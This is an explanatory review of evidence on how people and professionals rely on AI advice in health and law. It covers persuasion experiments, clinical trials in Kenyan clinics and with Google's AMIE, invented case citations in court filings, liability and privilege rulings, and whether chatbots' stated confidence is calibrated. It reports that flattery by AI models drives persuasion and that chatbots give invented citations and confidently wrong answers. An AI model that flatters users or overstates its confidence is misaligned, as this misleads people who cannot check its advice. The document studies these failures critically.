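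When participants saw the correct answer after each chat, they relied on the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Medical and legal advice, like other credence goods, usually comes without such feedback.

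An ordinary chatbot isn't meant to argue for wrong answers, and it is rarely wrong five times in a row. The experiment therefore shows that people are poor at detecting errors, but it doesn't measure how often they encounter them. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, which makes a sycophantic assistant more worrying.

In another of these experiments, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. Maier and colleagues' participants, who knew they were talking to an AI, also rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy than the human advisers. But the human advisers in both studies were other participants. It is reasonable to prefer ChatGPT to a stranger with no particular expertise, and this preference doesn't show that people would trust it over their own doctor.

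### What surveys add

In a 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year (cited in *CARE-BENCH* by Hua and colleagues). Of those users, 41%, or about 13% of all adults, said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. A February 2026 Gallup poll, cited by Tan and colleagues, found that one in four US adults used AI for health advice, and that about six in ten of those used it to prepare for an appointment. The KFF figure may be higher because "information" covers more than "advice".

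Many people, then, consult a chatbot before a doctor rather than instead of one. Convenience probably matters too. Hua and colleagues cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms and emotional health were more common in the evening and at night, when most surgeries are closed.

The evidence on law and money is thinner. Schneiders and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 45% of people said they were likely to use a chatbot for legal advice in future, with 58% saying so for tenancy law and 25% for civil disputes. These figures measure intentions, and some of those people will never have a legal problem. Erlei cites consumer reports in which high shares of people use AI to manage money, but these figures are hard to interpret because managing money can mean anything from sorting receipts to choosing a pension.

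It is harder to find out how many people check the advice or see a professional afterwards. The KFF figure counts everyone who looked something up before deciding, whether they then made an appointment or stayed at home. In the Fitbit study, 1,228 of the 13,917 participants (9%) reported a diagnosis from a health professional, either at the start or two weeks later. The others may have recovered, ignored the survey or decided that the chatbot's answer was enough. Of the 59 people in the visit-preparation study who reported seeing a clinician, about 70% said they had raised the topics they had prepared, but all 59 had already been planning a visit.

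Even a survey that asked people whether they had checked a chatbot's answer would not show how they checked it. One person who said yes may have called a pharmacist, while another may have asked the same chatbot whether it was sure. People are also poor judges of how much advice affects them. In a study by Maier and colleagues, participants found ChatGPT's advice more convincing than a human's, but they gave about as much to charity as people who received no advice.

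Surveys are weakest at measuring whether the advice was good. A person whose symptoms would have cleared up anyway may credit the chatbot, and someone who missed a tax deduction because the chatbot never mentioned it won't know to report it.

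## Professionals who use AI: trials in clinics and on test cases

Doctors who use an AI assistant usually do better on test cases than doctors who don't, but worse than the AI model working alone. Their results suffer more from not following good advice than from following bad advice. In Kenyan clinics, AI advice improved what clinicians wrote in patients' records, but a trial with more than 9,000 patients did not show that the patients were better off.

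### Penda Health's AI Consult

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. In early 2025 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its medical records software. When a clinician finishes typing in a field such as the diagnosis, the software automatically sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns, and yellow marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change their decision.

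*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda had randomly chosen about half of its clinicians to get AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI help. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The reported figures imply that about 29% of visits with AI Consult had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% of visits without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%.

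Those error rates are uncertain because two physicians who read the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with agreement of only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement can't easily explain the gap between the two groups, but better note-taking could explain part of it. The biggest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking and examination, and AI Consult gave a red alert when vital signs were missing from the notes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, chose the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis.

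Installing the tool had little effect by itself. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, but these differences could have been due to chance. They left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then had colleagues coach the clinicians with the tool and showed each one how they ranked on unresolved alerts. The rate fell to 20%, and the larger reductions in errors come from this later period.

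*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the same tool. The researchers gave it to 52 of 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. They counted treatment as having failed if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

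Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records still rated decisions in the AI group higher. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high in that group for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan.

#### How both results can be true

Most errors that reviewers find don't lead to treatment failure. In the 2025 study, reviewers found a treatment error in about half of visits, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people who visit a primary care clinic would recover with almost any treatment, or none.

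When failures are this rare, a trial needs a huge number of patients to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned theirs to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Suppose AI Consult prevented only 13% of failures, matching the reduction in treatment errors. The AI group would have had about 82 failures instead of 94. But chance alone would typically move the difference between two groups of this size by about 13 failures in either direction, so the trial would probably have missed the benefit.

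The raw percentages may also make the tool look worse than it was. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI. Such a reversal can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients but only 401 of the comparison group's. If failures were more common at clinics where the AI group had more patients, that would raise its raw failure rate even if the tool helped.

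The adjusted result is still uncertain, with a 95% interval from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, or from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. This makes a very large benefit unlikely but doesn't show that the tool had no effect.

The trial was even less able to detect differences in the worst outcomes. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group died or went to hospital. A trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these outcomes.

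Decisions may also have improved less than the records suggest. The software let clinicians copy AI Consult's suggestions into their notes, so the experts may have been partly grading GPT-4o's wording. More concrete measures, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotic treatment or whether clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure, showed no clear improvement, though some of those groups were small. However, the earlier rollout ended four days before the trial began, so clinicians in the comparison group may already have used AI Consult and learned from it, which would have narrowed the gap.

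### The AMIE study, which had no control group

Google has also tried its AMIE system with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 adults chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care practice in Boston. A physician watched every chat and could stop it. The doctor due to see the patient received the transcript, which included AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

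Eight weeks later, researchers looked up the final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases, among the first three in 75%, and at the top in 56%. Physicians who weren't told which plans came from AMIE found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between its plans and the doctors'. They rated the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

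Doctors who had read the AMIE transcript said in 57% of their surveys that it had probably or definitely changed what they did. Every patient used AMIE, so the study had no comparison group and can't show whether those changes improved anyone's care.

The comparison between AMIE and the doctors has a related problem. The doctors could examine patients and read their medical records, and many had also read AMIE's list. Their plans therefore show what doctors can do with AI help rather than alone.

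AMIE's list may have influenced the diagnoses that the researchers used to judge its accuracy. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which rested on the judgment of a doctor who might have seen the list. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower but still high for the 46 patients with a test-confirmed diagnosis.

No supervising physician had to stop a chat for safety reasons, but with only 100 chats, the true rate of such problems could still be about 3%. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems, where a mistake might be especially dangerous.

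### Ignoring good advice

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, especially when your own answer was right. Under-reliance means rejecting or overlooking correct advice when your own answer was wrong. A doctor could avoid under-reliance by copying every AI answer, but would then repeat all the AI's mistakes. Ignoring the AI completely would avoid those mistakes, but the doctor would gain nothing from its correct answers.

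In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written cases about kidney disease to 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists in France. Doctors in the AI group answered each case, saw GPT-5's suggestion, and could then change their answer. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of answers, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

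Under-reliance on GPT-5 was a bigger problem than over-reliance. When the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, doctors corrected only 85 of 178 answers (48%). Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 gave the same answer as the doctor, so the risk of being misled may be somewhat higher when its answer is different and wrong.

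The 85 corrections account for nearly all of the AI group's improvement, from 25.4% before the suggestions to 57.5% after. If the doctors had accepted every correct suggestion and kept all their own correct answers, they would have reached about 92%. So a doctor and an AI model could do much better together than either does alone, provided the doctor can tell which suggestions are right.

The improvement within the AI group probably overstates the benefit of GPT-5, because doctors in that group gave worse first answers than the doctors without AI. They may have tried less hard because they knew they would get help. The gap of about 20 points between the two groups is a fairer measure, but the doctors without GPT-5 had no other resources. Doctors who could look things up might have gained less from GPT-5.

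Wu and colleagues found that general doctors also relied too little on AI. In the trial that accompanied the later version of NOHARM, 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They used ordinary references for two, had access to GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. Access to AI improved their scores only modestly.

Twenty-nine of the 101 professionals apparently never sent GPT-5.4 a message. The others averaged 1.8 messages per case and often left its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's advice alone.

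Some of the omissions may not matter in practice, because a doctor writing a plan for a study might leave out routine advice they would give a patient in person. Physicians who used AI scored much higher than those who didn't, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because the physicians chose whether to use it. The two groups may have differed in skill, or physicians may have used AI more on some kinds of cases than others.

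Earlier trials, summarised by Bentegeac and colleagues, suggest that how doctors work with AI affects how well they perform. Goh and colleagues (2024) found no significant benefit from adding a language model to doctors' usual resources, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than either group of doctors. In a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), doctors scored 82% and 85% with two methods designed for collaborating with AI, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. Qazi and colleagues (2026) trained doctors to use AI before testing them and found a much larger difference. Doctors scored 71.4% with AI and 42.6% without it.

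These results don't justify removing the doctor, because written cases leave out much of a doctor's work. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians were more experienced.

Clinicians also fail to follow good advice when treating real patients. In the Penda trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed 195 alerts, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 439 of these, the clinician must have failed to fully follow sound advice, because only 82 of the 1,000 alerts were rated worse than mostly safe and appropriate, and only 195 were fully followed.

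### Accepting bad advice

Over-reliance is hard to measure because a doctor who gives the same wrong answer as an AI model may have reached it independently. To account for this, Cusacovich and colleagues also ran the AI in simulated consultations where the doctor couldn't see its suggestions. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Seeing the advice can therefore account for only about 17 percentage points of the 55.8%, and that difference wasn't statistically significant.

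Overall, doctors who could see the advice had a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% for those who couldn't.

The form of the advice may affect how often doctors accept it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI help. The other groups saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The ranges in the table depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

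| Form of advice | GPT-4's main diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed correct diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering other possibilities. They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice when the AI is wrong. The table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

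Step-by-step reasoning had an advantage partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it answered that way. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference to accuracy. The figures for wrong advice also come from very few cases: four with step-by-step reasoning, five with a diagnosis only and seven with a list. The results give some reason to be wary of lists, but they don't establish that reading an AI model's reasoning helps a doctor catch its mistakes.

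### Lawyers who use AI

Experiments with law students suggest that AI can improve legal work, but they are weaker evidence of whether a lawyer would catch its errors. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes one in which students with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better work than a control group, particularly when drafting contracts. Practising lawyers might gain less, because they have less to learn from an AI's draft, or they might be better at spotting its mistakes.

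In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced lawyers in a public defender's office tested Google's NotebookLM with 100 queries. They found invented citations, incorrect references to sources, incomplete answers and a failure to handle legal nuance. Experienced lawyers can evidently catch such errors when they are testing a tool. But the test had no comparison group, and it doesn't show how many errors they missed or how many they would catch while preparing a case under time pressure.

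## Case reports, court records and who answers for a mistake

Case reports and court rulings can show how a wrong AI answer got past the people who might have stopped it, but not how often this happens, because nobody records the answers that did no harm. When a lawyer or litigant files a citation that a chatbot invented, courts penalise that person, not the company that makes the chatbot.

### The bromide case

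*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known medical example. A 60-year-old man worried about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He then replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online, for three months. Doctors once prescribed bromide as a sedative, but it builds up in the body and can cause psychosis.

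The man went to a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He said at first that he took no medicines or supplements. El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025) reproduces his blood tests, which showed a chloride level of 126, above the normal maximum of 108. A high chloride reading can be a sign of bromide poisoning, because laboratory machines can mistake bromide for chloride. But according to Psychiatric Times (2025), his doctors didn't connect the results with bromide poisoning until they learned what he had been taking. By then he had developed hallucinations, and the hospital had held him in a psychiatric ward against his will.

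Nobody knows exactly what answer he got from ChatGPT. BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes that the doctors couldn't verify the conversation and put the question to ChatGPT themselves. The answer from the older version they used, ChatGPT 3.5, listed bromide among the possible replacements for chloride. It included a remark that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

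Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer could have been correct for that purpose, but it was dangerous for him because he planned to eat the bromide. If he had asked whether it was safe to eat sodium bromide every day, or told a pharmacist what he meant to do with it, he would probably have learned of the risk before buying any. Missing information also delayed his diagnosis, because his doctors didn't know about the bromide.

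### A diagnosis that doctors had missed

A chatbot can also identify a problem that professionals have missed. In September 2023 NBC's *Today* reported on a boy called Alex, who had seen 17 doctors over three years for chronic pain. His mother went through the notes from his MRI scan line by line and typed them into ChatGPT, along with details such as his refusal to sit cross-legged. ChatGPT suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue attached to the spinal cord restricts its movement. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis from the scans, and Alex had surgery.

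Alex's mother gave ChatGPT far more information than most people would, and she had a specialist check its suggestion before anyone acted on it. Still, the story is no better than the bromide case as evidence of how often chatbots are right, because reporters would be unlikely to cover parents who took a wrong suggestion to a neurosurgeon.

### How invented citations get into court

In *Garner v. Kadince*, which a Utah appeal court decided in May 2025, an unlicensed law clerk used ChatGPT while working on a petition, and the lawyers responsible filed it without reviewing it. Their opponents showed that one of the cases it cited, *Royer v. Nelson*, was not in any official database and existed only in ChatGPT's output. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings, records a $1,000 penalty. Anyone at the firm could have caught the error by looking up the case's name.

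In *Leiske v. Kidd*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided on 13 November 2026, a lawyer's brief cited real cases but included false quotations from them. When the lawyer learned of this, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed what the courts had decided. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm, which had adopted rules on AI and trained over 200 staff, was not penalized, but the lawyer had to pay $2,500 himself. Someone had to open the decisions and compare them with the brief to catch these errors, because looking up the case names would only have shown that the cases existed.

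A federal court in Oregon had already ruled on a similar correction in December 2025, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. That correction deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law they supported. The court held that this corrected nothing and called it a coverup. Penalties and fees in the case came to $110,204.38, the largest sum that Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, found for a US case involving a lawyer.

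Some lawyers thought their AI tool had already checked its citations. Lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that nonexistent authorities appeared across eight court filings. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer who had used the AI tool wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and that it checked its own citations.

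Others may not have meant to use a chatbot. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes the newspaper as saying it understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

A judge can miss an invented case too. In May 2026 a California appeal court reversed a judgment in *H. C. v. Contreras*. Charlotin attributes the fabricated case there to both a lawyer and a judge, though the use of AI is only implied.

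### What the database can and can't show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started the database in 2025 to find out whether hallucinated citations were a real problem in court. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most cases involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Lawyers are therefore involved in at least a third of the cases.

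Vaquill AI downloaded the data on 12 October 2026 and found a more exact split for the United States. Of 1,492 American entries, 885 (59%) involved self-represented people and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

Lawyers account for a smaller share of the entries in a separate British collection. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64 of 100 entries to self-represented people and 18 to lawyers or their firms. The other 18 are mixed or unclear.

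Charlotin includes warnings and some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved, so these counts don't measure how many lawyers were punished. Vaquill AI found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The counts also don't measure how many cases were invented, since one filing can contain several. In Canada, Zheng (2026) found at least 211 nonexistent cases in 111 decisions.

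Charlotin's figures don't establish whether self-represented people make errors more often than lawyers, and Lee warns that his own figures don't either. Self-represented people account for 59% of the American entries in Charlotin's database, but they brought only 16.8% of federal civil lawsuits in the 2025 fiscal year, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. However, the database also covers state courts, where people often appear without a lawyer, and judges may look harder at citations from someone with no legal training.

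The data can't provide an overall error rate either, because it leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed and AI-assisted filings with sound citations. There must be many such filings. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties. Without knowing the size of either group, people can read the same count in opposite ways. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, sees a "recurring systemic problem", while Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

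The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He largely credits better AI models and tools, but some of the fall is probably due to a delay in finding rulings. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November but had only 117 for the fourth quarter by then, so at least 33 of the additions seem to be older decisions. Better models may also be making mistakes that courts are less likely to flag. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside.

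### What a professional owes a client

A professional needs a licence, which a regulator can take away, but a chatbot has none. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), a federal appeals court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they first tried to correct the filing.

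Doctors and lawyers also owe their clients a duty of care, which means they must advise with reasonable skill and attention. If they don't, and a client is harmed as a result, the client can sue for negligence. Many professionals carry insurance that pays such claims, though most US states don't require lawyers to have it. The duty still applies when the professional uses AI. Under American court rules and the American Bar Association's guidance, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, whichever tool found the citations.

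Penalties for false citations don't necessarily help the client. In one Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay opposing counsel up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. To recover their own losses, his clients would normally have to bring a claim against him.

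OpenAI maintains that users shouldn't depend on ChatGPT in this way. When Live Science asked about the bromide case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services aren't intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Such terms set out what a company accepts responsibility for, but a court may not accept them as a complete defence.

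Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that an insurer tried a different argument in March 2026. It sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, alleging that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement. Even if the insurer proves this, the case wouldn't settle what OpenAI owes someone who follows ChatGPT's advice, because the woman who took the advice isn't the one suing.

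### Are conversations with a chatbot private?

Lawyers and doctors must keep their clients' and patients' information confidential. Attorney-client privilege also usually prevents an opponent in a legal case from demanding to know what a lawyer and client said to each other. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to health providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them, but it generally doesn't cover what people type into a consumer chatbot.

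American courts began to rule on whether privilege covers AI chats in February 2026. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff held that the government could read a criminal defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude, recorded in about 31 documents that the FBI had seized. Claude is not an attorney, and Rakoff wrote that this "alone disposes of Heppner's claim of privilege" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defendant's Own AI Legal Research Isn't Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege*, 2026). He added that Heppner couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to collect conversations and disclose them to authorities.

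Lawfare criticises the second reason, pointing out that law firms store privileged documents with cloud companies without losing the privilege, provided the companies take reasonable steps to keep them confidential. This is a good objection to treating a privacy policy as decisive, but it wouldn't have saved Heppner's claim, because Claude is not a lawyer.

People preparing their own court cases have done better under a separate rule, the work-product doctrine, which protects material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. Sharing the material usually ends the protection only if an opponent gets it or becomes likely to. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan refused to make a self-represented woman hand over her AI materials, reasoning that chatbots "are tools, not persons". In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado court extended the doctrine to another self-represented litigant's AI use.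 The law firm Jones Walker reports that later rulings in Texas and New York also protected AI work.

Rakoff rejected Heppner's work-product claim because Heppner had prepared the documents without his lawyer's direction. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* attributes the difference to whether the person using AI is representing themselves. So someone who asks a chatbot about their case on their own initiative may be worse off if they have a lawyer. These are trial court decisions, which other courts don't have to follow. They also concern preparation for a lawsuit, so they offer little reassurance to someone who asked about a symptom or a tax return years before any dispute.

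### People who can't use these protections

A professional's duty of care doesn't help people who can't afford to hire one. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, isn't surprised that self-represented people depend on cheap AI tools when most Americans can't afford a lawyer, and she calls it a scandal that the tools have failed so many of them. National Magazine adds that a lawyer might recognise a suspicious citation on instinct, but someone without legal training has nothing to compare it with. Even so, by March 2026, judges had fined at least 24 self-represented people in the US who had used AI in their cases, though Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that false citations were often only one of the reasons.

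AI helps some people bring cases they otherwise might not. One self-represented litigant, a software manager who speaks English as a second language, called it "a game changer" in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. The same article reports that the rise in lawsuits filed without lawyers hasn't necessarily brought more success in court. Charlotin still thinks AI has improved access to justice, according to Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

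The right to sue also does little for clients who never discover the mistake, as can happen with any credence good. Licensing could still protect these clients, because professionals train before they give advice and may take more care with everyone if they fear losing their licence. But the English comparison of solicitors with non-lawyer advisers suggests that a licence is only a rough guide to quality.

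## Whether confidence, explanations and disclaimers reveal errors

Someone who can't judge a chatbot's answer can still ask how confident it is. Recent models tend to report higher confidence when they are right, but on hard questions they also report high confidence in many wrong answers. Doctors' confidence has much the same weakness. Explanations and advice to see a professional are even less useful for telling whether a particular answer is wrong.

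### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and puts its confidence in each at 90%. If 90 are right, it is well calibrated. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

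Expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

The vertical bars mean that the sign is ignored, so the result doesn't show whether a model is too sure or not sure enough.

Good calibration alone doesn't help anyone find the errors. An adviser who says "70%" for every answer, and is right 70 times in 100, has a calibration error of zero. But the adviser has no discrimination (higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones), because every answer gets the same figure.

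Suppose another adviser says "99%" for each of 70 right answers and "90%" for each of 30 wrong ones. This adviser discriminates perfectly between right and wrong answers but has a calibration error of 27.7 points (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 90). A long-standing client could learn that "90%" means the answer is wrong, but a new client would probably follow all 100 answers.

Researchers often measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1 scored 0.811 despite a calibration error of 33 points.

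Calibration is easier to fix than discrimination. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that one simple adjustment removed most of the calibration error in two overconfident models. But letting a model skip the questions it was least sure about helped substantially only when the model was already accurate.

### Stated confidence in medicine and law

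*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions and asked each model to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had calibration errors of about 6 points, compared with 12.7 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 got more answers right than Claude (90.4% against 88.6%) but was overconfident, with a calibration error of 9.4 points.

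The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 4.1 points on skin questions to 14.1 on social and preventive medicine. Part of each gap is chance, because each specialty had only 100 questions. Even a perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer 90% confidence would be off by about 2.4 points on average. Boie and colleagues are also wrong to write that a 10-point gap means at least one answer in ten is confidently wrong. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 80% of the time is also off by 10 points, but none of its answers is confidently wrong.

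Whether AI models are overconfident or underconfident depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy science questions and overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right.

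In one of the six tests, models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. For the narrowest range, their estimates averaged 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. Across the whole test, confidence matched scores much more closely for models that reason before answering. Their confidence averaged 53.5% and their score 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models.

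A model's overall results can hide the questions on which its confidence is misleading. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, decide whether invented patients had probable Alzheimer's disease or memory problems caused by depression. It was right in 101 of 108 trials but its average confidence was only 78%, so it was underconfident overall. All seven errors involved patients with moderate evidence of Alzheimer's. In the nine trials where these patients also had some symptoms that pointed to depression, the model was right four times, but its confidence was still 73%.

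A statistically significant difference in confidence between right and wrong answers is not always useful. On China's nursing licence exam, *Performance of the Large Language Models* found that GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. The difference was significant, but a reader who rejected every answer rated below 8 would have avoided only four errors and accepted the other 67.

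Newer systems can do much better. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave 979 of its 1,271 answers a probability of at least 90%, and 26 of those (2.7%) were wrong. Another system, Solar Decide, gave 1,017 answers a probability that high, and 110 (10.8%) were wrong, about four times the error rate. The software calculates these probabilities, but a chatbot's users normally see only what it writes. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found calculated probabilities more accurate than stated ones in every model it tested, though the difference was tiny for GPT-4o.

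Evidence on law is more limited and less encouraging. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three consumer chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict on each, with a confidence score from 1 to 10.

| Chatbot | Wrong verdicts | Wrong verdicts with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 of 60 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 14 of 60 | 9 |
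| Meta AI | 19 of 60 | 19 |

Meta AI's confidence was near the maximum for every error it made. All three chatbots did worst on ten problems about a 2018 change in the law, yet their average confidence stayed at about 9. In one of these problems, a buyer had hired a third party to complete a deal without giving the seller the required 30 days' notice. Perplexity's answer used a made-up seven-day period instead. The prompt probably inflated the confidence scores, because it told the chatbots to act as a Supreme Court judge and deliver a definitive verdict. Asking for a straight yes or no may have a similar effect.

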